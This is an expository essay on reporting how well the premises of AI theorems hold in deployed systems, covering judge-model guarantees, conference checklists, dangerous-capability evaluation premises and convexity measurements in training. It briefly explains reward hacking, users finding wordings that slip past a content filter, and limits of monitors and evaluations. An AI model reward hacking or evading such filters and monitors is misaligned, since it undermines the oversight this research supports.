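# Reporting how well a theorem's premises hold in the AI systems it is applied to

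## What a theorem's premises are, and what it means to report on them

A theorem states that if certain conditions hold, then a conclusion follows. The conditions are the theorem's premises, which most papers call assumptions. A proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the premises, which is enough in pure mathematics. In the study of artificial intelligence, researchers prove results about idealised systems, and then they or their readers apply those results to real ones, such as chatbots, content filters, and agents that run commands on a computer. The real model or system to which someone applies a theorem is its target system. Applying the theorem requires a second claim, that the target system meets the premises. This claim is empirical, so someone has to check it by measurement, and it can be false even if the proof is correct.

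When a premise fails for a system, the theorem no longer gives a reason to believe its conclusion about that system, but the conclusion may still be true. It may hold for reasons unrelated to the proof, or nearly hold because the premise nearly does. Idealised premises usually fail to some degree, so it helps to ask how far they fail and how much of the conclusion survives. "Premise report" is a convenient label, not an established term, for a short statement placed beside a theorem that answers these two questions and names the systems on which someone checked the premises.

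### What alignment theorems are about

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems behave in line with what people intend and value. In *AI Alignment*, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) distinguish it from capability research because it is concerned more with what a system aims at than with how much it can do. Much of alignment theory is about what anyone can guarantee. In *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of theory about large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots), Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) ask whether robust alignment is mathematically achievable at all. Many of the results are negative. According to the summary in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026), one line of work uses voting theory to show that no rule for combining preferences can simultaneously meet certain natural conditions of fairness and independence.

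A trained model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a great many numbers, called its weights. Developers set the weights by running an automatic procedure over examples instead of writing rules by hand. The loss measures how badly the model does on each example, and training adjusts the weights so that the average loss falls. A policy is a rule that takes what a system has observed and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. A chatbot has a policy in this sense, with the next piece of text as its action. Nobody can write down a formula for "a helpful answer", so developers often collect human judgements on pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the chatbot's policy until its answers score well with the reward model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback,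 or RLHF. The reward model only approximates people's preferences, so a policy can come to score well on it with answers that people would dislike. Researchers call this failure reward hacking.

One theorem in Gan and colleagues' survey shows how much can hang on a premise that looks like a technicality. Suppose a weak model labels some data and a strong model trains on those labels. In experiments the strong model has ended up better than its teacher, and theorists want to know when to expect that. Several groups have proved an inequality of this form:

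$$\mathrm{KL}(F^\star, F_{sw}) \le \mathrm{KL}(F^\star, F_w) - \mathrm{KL}(F_{sw}, F_w)$$

Here $F^\star$ is the correct labelling, $F_w$ is the weak model, $F_{sw}$ is the strong model after training on the weak model's labels, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two sets of predictions are. Under the theorem, the strong model improves on the weak model by at least as much as the two disagree. The premise is that the functions the strong model can reach in this training form a convex set, which means that blending any two of them gives a third that the model can also reach. An engineer can measure the disagreement between two models fairly easily, but the proof doesn't establish whether a real network's reachable functions form a convex set. Gan and colleagues cite later analyses of the same phenomenon that don't assume convexity. So an engineer who finds the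 premise false of her own model has lost one argument for expecting the improvement, but others may remain.

Impossibility theorems need the same second claim, but here a failed premise is good news because the impossibility may not apply. Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that formal certification of alignment is impossible over an open-ended range of inputs. Deciding whether a system has any non-trivial alignment property is NP-hard for feedforward networks (no known method solves every case in reasonable time as the networks grow) and undecidable for architectures that can carry out any computation (no method could ever solve every case). The open-ended range of inputs is a premise, so the result has no practical force for a system that accepts only a few thousand possible inputs, because somebody can test every one. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence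 (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that every faithful method of verification leaves a gap when a system keeps changing itself. It concedes, however, that whether a particular deployed system ever falls into that gap is an empirical question that no general theorem can answer in advance.

### Four kinds of premise

The premises in this literature concern the data, the loss, the agent, or the people whose feedback trains it.

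A standard premise about data is that examples are "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn independently from the same distribution. A distribution specifies how often each possible input occurs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the premise that training and test data share a distribution as a contract on which the usual account of supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) depends. The i.i.d. premise fits language models poorly because their training text mixes web pages, books, code and scientific articles. Gan and colleagues count extending classical theory to such data among the field's basic open problems.

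Premises about the loss usually concern its shape. One is again convexity, this time of the loss as a function of the weights. A convex loss is bowl-shaped, so a procedure that keeps taking suitable steps downhill approaches the lowest value. The losses of deep networks are generally not convex. Other premises about the loss can hold by definition. For example, a proof may need every loss to lie between 0 and 1, which is always true of a loss that counts 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer.

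The usual idealisation of an agent is that it acts optimally, meaning that in every situation its policy picks an action with the highest expected reward. Some well-known theorems on whether agents tend to seek power assume this. Training does not guarantee it, because developers stop when they run out of time or money, or when the policy stops improving, and the resulting policy is one that did well in the situations included in training.

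Theorems about learning from feedback also make assumptions about people, for example that all their judgements express a single, stable set of preferences, with some random error. Ji and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this. Annotators come from different cultures and have different biases, some may slant their answers on purpose, and people struggle to evaluate what they see on hard tasks. A single reward model may also fail to represent a society whose members want different things. Some of the theory also assumes a particular form for the reward, for instance that it is a weighted sum of features (a linear reward model).

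A theorem's conclusion can reverse depending on which premise fails. Gan and colleagues describe a result by Azar and others that compares RLHF with direct preference optimisation, a method that skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on human comparisons. RLHF performs better when the best policy lies outside the range that the policy model can represent. Direct preference optimisation performs better when instead the reward model has the wrong form. A developer who wants to use this theorem to choose a method has to find out which condition holds in her system, and both may hold to some degree.

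### A guarantee of at most 1% errors

Suppose a model screens messages for harmful content. Its developers test it and prove that it errs on at most 1% of inputs, provided that the inputs in deployment come from the same distribution as the test inputs.

In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) derive guarantees of this type for judges, which are language models that read a prompt and another model's response and rule on whether the exchange is safe. Their theorem puts a ceiling on a judge's average loss with 95% confidence. The ceiling depends on the judge's loss on a sample, the size of that sample, and how compactly the judge's fine-tuning can be encoded. They compute it for five judges on four benchmarks. The premise, which they state explicitly, is that the monitored model's weights, the procedure that turns its probabilities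 into text, its standing instructions and the mix of prompts all stay as they were at certification. Any change that alters the certified distribution requires a new computation, so an operator who rewrites the monitored model's standing instructions may lose the certificate even if the judge is unchanged.

The operator can check a stated premise, and a premise report would give her the result. The report would start with the degree of satisfaction, which is a measurement of how close the target system comes to meeting the premise. For the message filter, this would be some distance between the test inputs and the inputs that users actually send. Writing down a distribution does not supply this measurement. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes this point about open-ended conversation, where the next message may depend on the user's choices,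 the model's last response and the design of the interface, so past conversations alone cannot identify the process behind future ones. The paper allows that a bounded workflow may permit a defensible model of the inputs.

*From Approximation to Emergence* distinguishes three ways the distribution can move. For the filter, covariate shift would mean that users start to write about new topics while the line between harmful and harmless stays the same. Under label shift, the share of harmful messages changes, but harmful messages look as they did before. Under concept shift, the rule changes, as when the company revises its policy and a message that used to be acceptable now counts as harmful. In that case, a distance computed from the messages alone could be zero even though the guarantee no longer applied. A full statement of the premise therefore has to cover the inputs together with their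 correct labels.

The next item is the effect of a violation, or how much the conclusion weakens when the premise fails by a given amount. A slight drift in the messages might raise the 1% ceiling a little or remove it altogether, and the theorem alone doesn't settle which. A sensitivity analysis works out the effect for a range of stated departures. It can also yield a breakdown value, the smallest violation at which the conclusion of interest no longer follows. For an operator who can tolerate 5% errors, that is the smallest drift at which the analysis no longer rules out an error rate above 5%. She can compare the measured distance with this value to see how much margin she has.

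The remaining part of the report names the systems measured, and a model's name is seldom enough to identify them. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, treat deployed behaviour as a function of the model's weights, the software around the model (prompts, memory, tools, interface) and the context of use. Their example is a clinical assistant in two versions with identical weights, which no test of the weights alone can tell apart. One version passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns its first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies, and withholds any recommendation until it has that information.

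The effect of the surrounding software also varies. Vishwarupe and colleagues ran three frontier models under four set-ups, producing 180 transcripts, and one of the things they scored was how well the answers helped a user check them. The same set of instructions raised one model to the top of that scale and left another model's score unchanged. A measurement made on one combination of model and set-up therefore can't be assumed to hold for another until someone shows that it does.

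A premise report for the message filter could be three sentences long. It would state how far last month's messages were from the test set, what the 1% guarantee weakens to at that distance, and that both figures are for version two of the filter in the company's English-language support channel. Someone who installs the same weights in a children's game would have to measure again.

### Two meanings of "effect size"

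The "effect size" of a violated premise can mean the size of the deviation, which for the filter is how far the deployed messages have moved from the test set. It can also mean the size of the consequence, which is how far the error rate may rise above 1%. "Degree of satisfaction" and "effect of a violation" are separate terms because neither quantity can be inferred from the other. If half of all messages begin to arrive in a new layout that doesn't affect the filter's decisions, the deviation is large but the error rate stays the same. The overall mix of messages barely changes if a few users find a wording that the filter always misses, yet those users can then get any message past it.

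*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a difference in distribution does not by itself establish failure, and that no general rule links a larger distance between distributions to a larger risk of catastrophe. Changes confined to rare but consequential cases may matter even when average performance holds steady.

The consequence also depends on which conclusion someone cares about. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) reports a test of language models that sort network traffic into five categories, such as normal traffic and denial-of-service attacks. The test used conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of labels instead of a single one and guarantees that the set will miss the right label at most 10% of the time, provided that the calibration data and the new data are exchangeable (reordering them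 would leave their joint probabilities unchanged). The researchers deliberately broke this premise by calibrating each model on one dataset and running it on another with the same weights and threshold. In all 12 combinations they tried, the sets missed the right label on every one of 2,000 samples.

The researchers scored each model's single best guess separately, because a model can stay partly accurate under a shift that pushes its confidence below the threshold. The same deviation can therefore invalidate one conclusion while only weakening another. The theorem remained true because it covers only exchangeable data, but for the same reason it gave no guaranteed warning that the premise had failed. The researchers recommend monitoring the label sets, including their average size, and consider the signal hard to miss under a shift this severe.

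## What has been proposed, from stating assumptions to measuring them

Critics, conference organisers and policy researchers have pressed for more openness about premises. Their requests fall into four kinds, listed here roughly in order of the work involved. The example is again the message filter, whose developers proved that it errs on at most 1% of inputs if those inputs come from the test distribution.

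- State the premise. The developers write into the theorem that deployment inputs must follow the same distribution as the test inputs.
- Justify the premise. They give a reason to believe it, for instance that they drew the test inputs at random from the company's own recent traffic.
- Say how robust the result is if the premise fails. They work out what happens to the 1% ceiling as the distribution moves.
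- Measure the premise in named systems. They compute how far this month's messages are from the test set, and publish the number together with the version of the filter and the channel it runs in.

To tell how much of a theorem's guarantee is left, an operator needs to know how far the system departs from a premise and how much that departure raises the theorem's upper bound. An engineer can measure the departure without knowing its effect on the guarantee, and a mathematician can work out that effect without a trained model. A good justification for a premise can sometimes make measurement unnecessary, as when a loss lies between 0 and 1 by definition.

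### The complaint about "mathiness"

The worry that theorems in machine learning papers have little to do with the systems in those papers is older than most alignment theory. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) uses the economist Paul Romer's word "mathiness" for writing that mixes formal and informal claims without explaining how they are related. Vague definitions can then hide problems in the theory, and the surrounding equations can make a weak prose argument seem more authoritative. Lipton recalls an experienced colleague telling him that a paper of his needed more equations, because reviewers tend to take equations as a sign of technical depth.

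One form of mathiness is the spurious theorem, which authors include to lend weight to empirical results that it doesn't support. Lipton and Steinhardt's best-known example is the paper that introduced Adam, a procedure for adjusting a network's weights during training. Adam worked well in experiments on non-convex losses, but the paper's convergence theorem assumed convex losses. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong. Steinhardt also listed one of his own papers because its discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" had little bearing on the algorithm it proposed.

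The Adam case is a useful test of the demand to state premises because the theorem's convexity premise was stated openly. A reader who knew that the losses of deep networks are generally not convex could see that the theorem didn't cover them. Lipton and Steinhardt also want authors to make clear how their theoretical analysis relates to their empirical claims, which here would have meant admitting that the theorem was about a different kind of problem. This goes some way towards justification, but they don't ask anyone to measure how far real losses depart from convexity, or to work out whether a weaker form of the theorem would still hold.

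Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026), in *pAI/MSc*, cite this complaint as a reason for building higher standards into AI tools that help write theory papers. Their system uses 23 specialised AI agents to turn a researcher's hypothesis into a draft, with instructions to align the mathematics with the experiments. In its stricter modes, the final checks cover such things as how the theorems depend on one another and whether each claim can be traced to its support. Abdelmoneum and colleagues say that passing these checks doesn't certify scientific correctness. A draft could therefore pass even if its theorems rely on a premise that no real network satisfies.

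### What conference checklists require

The most widely used standard comes from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the main venues for machine learning research. Its program chairs introduced a checklist for authors in 2021. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained that they hoped authors would address the gaps in their work, or at least document them. Most of the questions were therefore about transparency. One was "Did you describe the limitations of your work?", and authors could answer "no" without being rejected for it.

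Two items concern premises. The table gives the NeurIPS wording from 2022 and from the 2026 template.

| Item | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, question | "Did you state the full set of assumptions of all theoretical results?" | For each result, does the paper provide "the full set of assumptions and a complete ..." |
| Theory, guidance | "All assumptions should be clearly stated or referenced in the statement of any theorems." | Same sentence |
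| Limitations, question | "Did you describe the limitations of your work?" | "Does the paper discuss the limitations of the work performed by the authors?" |
| Limitations, guidance | Point out strong assumptions and "how robust your results are to violations of these assumptions" | Point out strong assumptions and "how robust the results are to violations of these assumptions" |

The NeurIPS checklist's questions about premises and proofs barely changed between 2022 and 2026. The 2026 edition combines the two questions into one and adds that the proof should be correct. Explaining an answer used to be optional, but NeurIPS now asks for a sentence or two of justification after each. It also rejects papers that omit the checklist, although answering "no" is still generally acceptable.

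The guidance on limitations goes further than the theory item. It gives examples of premises that may fail, including independence and noiseless settings, and tells every author at a major conference to consider how such premises could fail in real use and what would follow. But neither item in the 2026 edition requires a measurement. An author can answer "yes" to both by listing every premise, proving the theorem, and adding a paragraph conceding that real data are probably not independent.

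NeurIPS asks less of theory papers in its instructions for reviewers. Authors now choose a contribution type, and "Theory" is for papers that contribute mainly analyses and proofs. For these papers, NeurIPS tells reviewers that "Empirical validation is not necessary" and that they shouldn't penalise a paper for having no experiments. Reviewers do have to judge whether the premises are appropriate, but must weigh this against the novelty of the result and the norms of the existing literature. The leniency is sensible in that a new mathematical framework can be worth publishing before anyone knows which systems it fits. The appeal to existing norms is harder to defend if someone wants to apply the theorem, because a premise could pass as appropriate on the grounds that earlier papers used it, even if none of their authors checked it.

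NeurIPS does tie the strength of a claim to a check on a premise in one place, its guidance on error bars for experiments. Researchers often draw error bars that extend two standard errors either side of an average. If the errors follow a Normal distribution (the bell curve), such a bar is roughly a 95% confidence interval. The guidelines advise authors who haven't verified that the errors are Normal to report a two-sigma bar rather than a 96% confidence interval. A similar rule for theorems would let the filter's developers claim their 1% ceiling only for channels where someone had compared the incoming messages with the test set.

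The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) has a reproducibility checklist for its 2026 conference, which authors don't have to submit. Its criteria for reproducible theory include a clear and formal statement of all premises. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) appears to demand much more. Its *Reproducibility Checklist* for the 2023 conference contains the item "All theoretical claims are demonstrated empirically to hold", as does a *Reproducibility Checklist* (2025) attached to a later paper.

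But this item is about conclusions, so the filter's developers could satisfy it by running the filter on another few thousand messages and finding errors on fewer than 1% of them. That would be good evidence about those messages and others like them, but it wouldn't show whether next month's users will send similar messages. A conclusion can also hold where a premise fails, so a successful test of the conclusion doesn't show that the premise holds. Testing the conclusion directly is often the better choice when it's possible. People turn to a theorem when they can't do this, for example because the conclusion is about every future input, and then they have to check the premises.

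### Barnett and Thiergart's "Declare and Justify"

Work on AI evaluations states the demand for justification most fully. These evaluations test whether a model can do dangerous things, such as hack into computers or help design a biological weapon. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that an evaluation supports a claim of safety only if a series of premises holds, and that developers should have to publish and defend these premises.

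An evaluator can't ask a model to build a weapon, so she gives it a proxy task, an easier or safer task meant to stand in for the dangerous one. If the model fails the proxy task, she would like to conclude that it would fail the dangerous task too. This follows only if the model must be able to do the proxy task in order to do the dangerous one. If it could reach the dangerous result without the tested skill, its failure on the proxy task shows very little.

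Barnett and Thiergart list ten premises of this sort, three about existing models and seven about forecasts of future ones. Forecasts rely on precursor capabilities, skills that evaluators expect a model to acquire before a dangerous one. Their November 2024 verdicts on these premises often differ depending on whether the harm would come from people misusing the model or from the model acting autonomously.

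| Premise | Barnett and Thiergart's verdict |
|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every way an existing model could cause harm | Perhaps justifiable for misuse; may be much harder for autonomous action |
| The proxy tasks are a good measure of the dangerous tasks | Potentially justifiable for misuse; unclear how for autonomous action |
| Evaluators have drawn out the model's full abilities | Perhaps justifiable for misuse, if evaluators get more access than users do; unclear how for autonomous action |
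| Evaluators have considered every way the next models could cause harm | Not yet justifiable for misuse; not feasible for autonomous action |
| Proxy tasks measure the precursor capabilities, and evaluators draw these out fully (two premises) | Similar difficulties to those for existing models |
| Dangerous capabilities can't arise without the precursors | No rigorous justification at present |
| The gap in computing power between precursor and danger is wide enough to give warning | No robust justification, since nobody can predict the gap's size or even its existence |
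| Evaluators track everything that increases capabilities | May be feasible, especially if developers must report honestly |
| Forecasts based on evaluations are accurate | No track record yet |

Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish the list of assumptions with a justification for each, and that outside experts review it. They would halt development of a high-risk system if the developer supplies no list or the reviewers aren't satisfied. They would still run evaluations whose premises nobody can justify, because the results are informative, but they object to presenting those results as an argument that a system is safe.

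Much of this carries over to theorems. Both a theorem and an evaluation establish something in a restricted setting, and in both cases someone needs further premises to extend it to a system in use. Declaring the premises is easier for a theorem. Barnett and Thiergart describe their list as non-exhaustive, and it's hard to see how anyone could show that such a list was complete, whereas a proof uses a finite set of premises that a careful reader can extract. (The proof doesn't cover the step from symbols to the world, such as the claim that the filter's loss counts as errors the things the company would call errors.)

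Their standard for accepting premises applies less well to theorems. For high-risk systems, they want development to stop unless reviewers judge the premises to hold "with very high probability". This suits a premise that is simply true or false, such as the claim that one skill always appears before another. But theorems often rest on idealisations, such as identical distributions, that are almost never exactly true of a deployed system. Reviewers who applied the standard literally would reject most theorems, including some whose conclusions hardly change when a premise is slightly violated. They would do better to measure how closely a premise holds and compare the result with a breakdown value.

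The duty to justify may also fall on someone else. Barnett and Thiergart place it on the developer, who claims that the system is safe. A theorist may have made no claim about any deployed system. If a company later cites her theorem in its safety argument, the company is asserting that its system meets the premises, and by Barnett and Thiergart's reasoning it should have to defend that assertion.

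### A table of approaches and premises

In an online discussion of formal methods for alignment (methods that use mathematically checked proofs), one participant suggested comparing research programmes by their premises. A table would list approaches to alignment as rows and premises as columns, with marks showing which premises each approach needs. Readers could then rank the approaches by how well grounded their premises are overall. Researchers would make progress by replacing a broad premise with a better grounded one and improving the proof to match. The participant's example of a broad premise was that purely self-supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict parts of its training data, never produces strategic behaviour. The participant thought this premise was almost certainly impossible to justify in the real world but still a good starting point for reasoning about other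 schemes.

Someone else in the discussion pointed out that formal methods don't test the premises they start from, and that much early research happens before anyone can write its premises down. The table would at least expose the premises to criticism and make it obvious when several approaches depend on the same doubtful one.

Ranking the approaches is the difficult part, because a conclusion that needs several premises usually needs all of them at once. Suppose one approach has four premises that are each 99% likely to hold and a fifth that is 20% likely, while another has two premises that are each 80% likely. The first approach has the higher average, 83% against 80%, but if the chances are independent, all of its premises hold together only 19% of the time, compared with 64% for the second. Even a correct calculation treats premises as true or false, so it has the same problem with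 idealisations as Barnett and Thiergart's standard. The entries would also have to differ between target systems, because the same filter may nearly meet a premise in a support channel and fall far short of it in a children's game.

### No general call for measured premises

No text from 2025 or 2026 appears to contain a general request that alignment theorists measure their premises in trained models and publish the results beside their theorems. The nearest request is in optimisation theory, the mathematics behind training procedures, where Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky call for empirical verification of the premises used. Vishwarupe and colleagues insist on specifying the whole set-up, including prompts and tools, which would help to identify the system measured, but they discuss evaluation results, not the premises of theorems.

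In its paper checklist, NeurIPS already tells authors to reflect on how their premises might fail in practice. It could add a line where authors report any measurements of how well the premises hold, and name the systems measured. It could accept "not measured" as an answer, much as it accepts "no" elsewhere. A theorist without a trained model would be no worse off, and a company that wanted to rely on the theorem would know which measurements it still had to make. The extra line might not change what authors do, however.

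## Measuring how far a premise holds

Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky called for empirical checks on the premises of optimisation theory and also carried some out. In *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024), they took premises that real networks don't strictly satisfy and measured how closely training runs behave as if the premises held. The theorems are about convergence, meaning how close a training procedure will bring the loss to some target within a given number of steps. None is about safety, but the study shows in detail how to turn a yes-or-no premise into a number.

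### From convexity to a convexity ratio

Let $x$ be the list of all a network's weights and $F(x)$ its average loss. The gradient $\nabla F(x)$ points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, and its length is the steepness of that rise. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how far.

A differentiable loss is convex if every pair of points $x$ and $y$ satisfies

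$$F(x) - F(y) \le \langle \nabla F(x),\, x - y \rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies matching entries of two lists and adds the results. The inequality means that extending the slope at $x$ in a straight line to $y$ never underestimates the drop in loss. A single pair of points that breaks the inequality makes a loss non-convex, and deep networks have such pairs. But knowing that a loss is non-convex doesn't tell an engineer whether convex theory explains a particular training run.

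The convexity gap for a chosen pair is the right side of the inequality minus the left. A convex loss always gives a gap of zero or more, and the size of a negative gap measures how badly the inequality fails. Tran and colleagues follow the weights $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ through a training run and compare each with a reference point $y$. The gap describes the loss very locally when $y$ is the previous set of weights, and over a much longer distance when $y$ is the set of weights at the end of training.

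The convexity ratio adds up each side over the $T$ steps of the run and divides:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\sum_t \langle \nabla F(x_t),\, x_t - y \rangle}{\sum_t \big(F(x_t) - F(y)\big)}$$

This ratio is at least 1 for a convex loss, as long as the average loss during the run is higher than the loss at $y$. For example, the single-weight loss $F(x) = |x|^p$ is lowest at 0, so let $y = 0$. The slope at a positive $x$ is $p x^{p-1}$, so the inner product is $p x^p$ and the ratio is exactly $p$ wherever the run goes. The ordinary parabola has a ratio of 2. The square root of $|x|$ has a ratio of 0.5, and it isn't convex because it flattens out as $|x|$ grows. Its negative gradient still points toward 0, but extrapolating the slope to 0 predicts only half the actual drop in loss.

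### How the ratio changes the theorem

The reason for choosing this ratio is its place in the standard convergence proof. Each step of gradient descent is $x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta g_t$, where $g_t$ is the gradient at $x_t$. Expanding the squared distance to $y$ gives

$$\|x_{t+1} - y\|^2 = \|x_t - y\|^2 - 2\eta \langle g_t, x_t - y \rangle + \eta^2 \|g_t\|^2$$

Now add this up over the run. The distances cancel except for the first and last. Suppose that the weights start at distance $D$ from $y$ and that no gradient is longer than $G$. Then

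$$\sum_t \langle g_t, x_t - y \rangle \le \frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta T G^2}{2}$$

The learning rate $\eta = D/(G\sqrt{T})$ minimizes the right side, and with it the average inner product is at most $DG/\sqrt{T}$. The proof first uses convexity in the next step, where it replaces each inner product with $F(x_t) - F(y)$, which is no larger, and concludes that the average excess loss compared with $y$ is also at most $DG/\sqrt{T}$.

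If the convexity ratio is at least $K$, with $K$ between 0 and 1, the sum of the excess losses is at most $1/K$ times the sum of the inner products. The last step then gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \big(F(x_t) - F(y)\big) \le \frac{DG}{K\sqrt{T}}$$

The bound grows by a factor of $1/K$. Because the bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of steps, guaranteeing the original accuracy takes $1/K^2$ times as many steps.

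| Convexity ratio | Bound on average excess loss | Steps for the original bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 2 times as large | 4 times as many |
| 0.1 | 10 times as large | 100 times as many |
| Negative | none from this argument | none from this argument |

The argument fails when the ratio is negative because the proof only sets an upper limit on the inner products. If their sum is below zero, they satisfy that limit whatever the loss does. For someone who can tolerate a bound twice as large as the theorem's, the breakdown value is 0.5.

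Textbook versions often also bound the loss at the average of all the weights visited. This uses convexity a second time, between different points, and the ratio doesn't cover that use. A theorist can avoid the second use by taking the weights from a randomly chosen step of the run instead, since their expected loss is the average that the proof has already bounded.

### What Tran and colleagues found in training runs

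The study included simple problems known to be convex, such as logistic regression on public datasets, to check that the measures behave as they should. The deep networks were ResNet-18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet image collections, and two language models, BERT and GPT-2. Tran and colleagues used two optimisers, which turn gradients into steps. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples and keeps part of its previous direction. AdamW, a version of Adam, scales the step separately for each weight.

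Tran and colleagues found that the losses looked convex from one step to the next, as Xing and others had seen earlier in image classifiers trained with SGD. The inequalities that convex proofs rely on often but not always held in deep learning, even though the losses were non-convex overall. Tran and colleagues don't think convexity alone can explain why deep learning works.

Smoothness did worse. A loss is $L$-smooth if its gradient never changes by more than $L$ times the distance moved:

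$$\|\nabla F(x) - \nabla F(y)\| \le L\,\|x - y\|$$

Smoothness is a separate condition from convexity. A sine wave is smooth but not convex, while the V-shaped function $|x|$ is convex but not smooth, because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. Many networks contain components with this kind of kink, so they can't be strictly smooth. To find out whether the kinks matter in practice, Tran and colleagues computed the instantaneous smoothness, which is the change in a batch's gradient from one set of weights to the next, divided by the distance between the two sets. They tracked its largest value and a running average.

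With well-tuned learning rates, the values seemed to stay below some ceiling in every experiment. A yes-or-no test might count that as a pass, since the premise only asks for some finite $L$. But in many cases the measured values were between a thousand and a million, and the size of $L$ matters a great deal. For plain gradient descent, smoothness implies

$$F(x_{t+1}) \le F(x_t) - \eta\left(1 - \frac{L\eta}{2}\right)\|\nabla F(x_t)\|^2$$

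This guarantees progress only if $\eta$ is below $2/L$. If $L$ is a million, the learning rate has to be below two millionths.

The measurements also depended on the training schedule. Smoothness values rose when the learning rate fell, for example in the CIFAR-10, ImageNet and BERT experiments, which each used a different schedule. With a constant learning rate, the loss looked much smoother. Adam tended to have lower values than SGD when the learning rate changed, but SGD was more likely to have the lower values when it was constant. A smoothness figure is therefore of little use without the optimiser and schedule.

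### Measuring what the proof uses

Tran and colleagues don't regard these smoothness values as the best test of smoothness-based theory, because a proof needs more than a limit on how fast gradients change. In a typical proof, the guaranteed fall in loss comes from a negative inner product between the gradient and the step. The gradient over all possible data can't be computed, and using the current batch would make the inner product too negative, because the optimiser has already used that batch to choose the step. Tran and colleagues instead measure the gradient at the new weights on a fresh batch and compute its inner product with the step just taken. They call the result the update correlation.

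The update correlation was negative on average in the convex problems, as the theory predicts. In almost every deep learning experiment it was positive on average, even though the loss was going down. The one exception was GPT-2 on the Pile, a text collection, and shuffling the data or switching to another collection changed the sign. In a further experiment with GPT-2 on the Pile, the running total of the update correlation rose throughout, so the exception doesn't look very stable.

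The loss can fall while the update correlation is positive. For example, let $F(x) = x^2/2$, whose gradient is $x$, and let $\eta = 1.9$. From $x = 1$ the step is −1.9 and lands at −0.9. The loss falls from 0.5 to 0.405, but the gradient at the new point is −0.9 and its product with the step is +1.71. The step has overshot the minimum and landed slightly lower on the other side. Tran and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in deep networks, with the optimiser bouncing between the walls of a narrow ravine.

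The example also qualifies their result. This loss is smooth, with $L = 1$, and the inequality above correctly predicts that the loss falls, because the learning rate of 1.9 is below $2/L$. For plain gradient descent, smoothness guarantees a negative update correlation only if the learning rate is below $1/L$. A positive value therefore rules out the very common proofs that rely on short steps, but not every argument from smoothness.

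Tran and colleagues' main lesson is to measure the quantities a proof uses as well as the global premise. Either can fail when the other appears to hold. These losses are not convex, yet the inequality that the proof takes from convexity often held. Smoothness looked acceptable if any finite constant is allowed, but the quantity that smoothness proofs need to be negative was usually positive. In their abstract, Tran and colleagues single out the convex identities as often holding, but they sound more pessimistic in their conclusion, where they write that the commonly assumed identities mostly fail in practice. Anyone citing the study should say which identity they mean.

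Even when a premise scores well, a theorem doesn't help if its conclusion is about the wrong thing. For example, momentum often speeds up training, and a useful theory would explain why. In *Understanding Polyak's Momentum in Deep Learning May Require Rethinking Non-Convex Optimization*, Kim and Yun study the average length of the gradient, the usual measure in smooth non-convex theory. They show that the worst case for several methods with momentum can be worse than the guarantee for the same methods without it, even when each uses its best constant step size. This result is about worst cases under the standard premises, so better measurements of smoothness in real networks wouldn't close the gap between the theory and the speedup seen in practice.

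Sometimes a small change to the algorithm makes a premise unnecessary. Suppose that the optimiser has chosen a step $\Delta$ and multiplies it by a random number $s$ drawn from the exponential distribution with mean 1. Integration by parts then gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[F(x + s\Delta) - F(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\langle \nabla F(x + s\Delta),\, \Delta \rangle\big]$$

The expected change in loss now equals an inner product that can be estimated without assuming a limit on curvature. Tran and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 with both optimisers, and the running total of the inner products closely followed that of the changes in loss. Other alternatives to smoothness are harder to check. One line of theory replaces the gradient with the direction towards the solution of a nearby, easier problem, but measuring that direction seems to require solving the easier problem at every step. Tran and colleagues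 leave a practical test of it as an open question.

### One reference point and one path

The convexity ratio is much weaker than convexity, so a non-convex loss can score well on it. Convexity must hold for every pair of points, while the ratio only compares the points on one path with one reference point, $y$. Those comparisons are enough for the proof above, but the result then depends on the choice of $y$. Theorists usually take $y$ to be the best possible set of weights. Nobody knows where that is for a deep network, so people use the weights at the end of training instead. The bound then shows that the average loss during the run isn't far above the final loss, but not that the final loss is low. A run that ends with a high loss could still have an excellent ratio.

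Using the final weights also means nobody can compute the ratio until training is over. An engineer can use it to explain a finished run, but to get a guarantee before paying for the next run, she has to assume it will resemble the last. A different learning rate, or even just a different random starting point, gives a different training path.

Researchers can test whether runs resemble each other. *No Wrong Turns* (2023) measures the angle between each batch gradient and the line from the final weights to the current ones. It does this for ResNets of several depths and widths on ImageNet, and for a Transformer (the design behind current language models) trained with several batch sizes. The cosine of this angle has the same sign as one term in the numerator of the convexity ratio. The measurements followed stable, predictable patterns across these settings.

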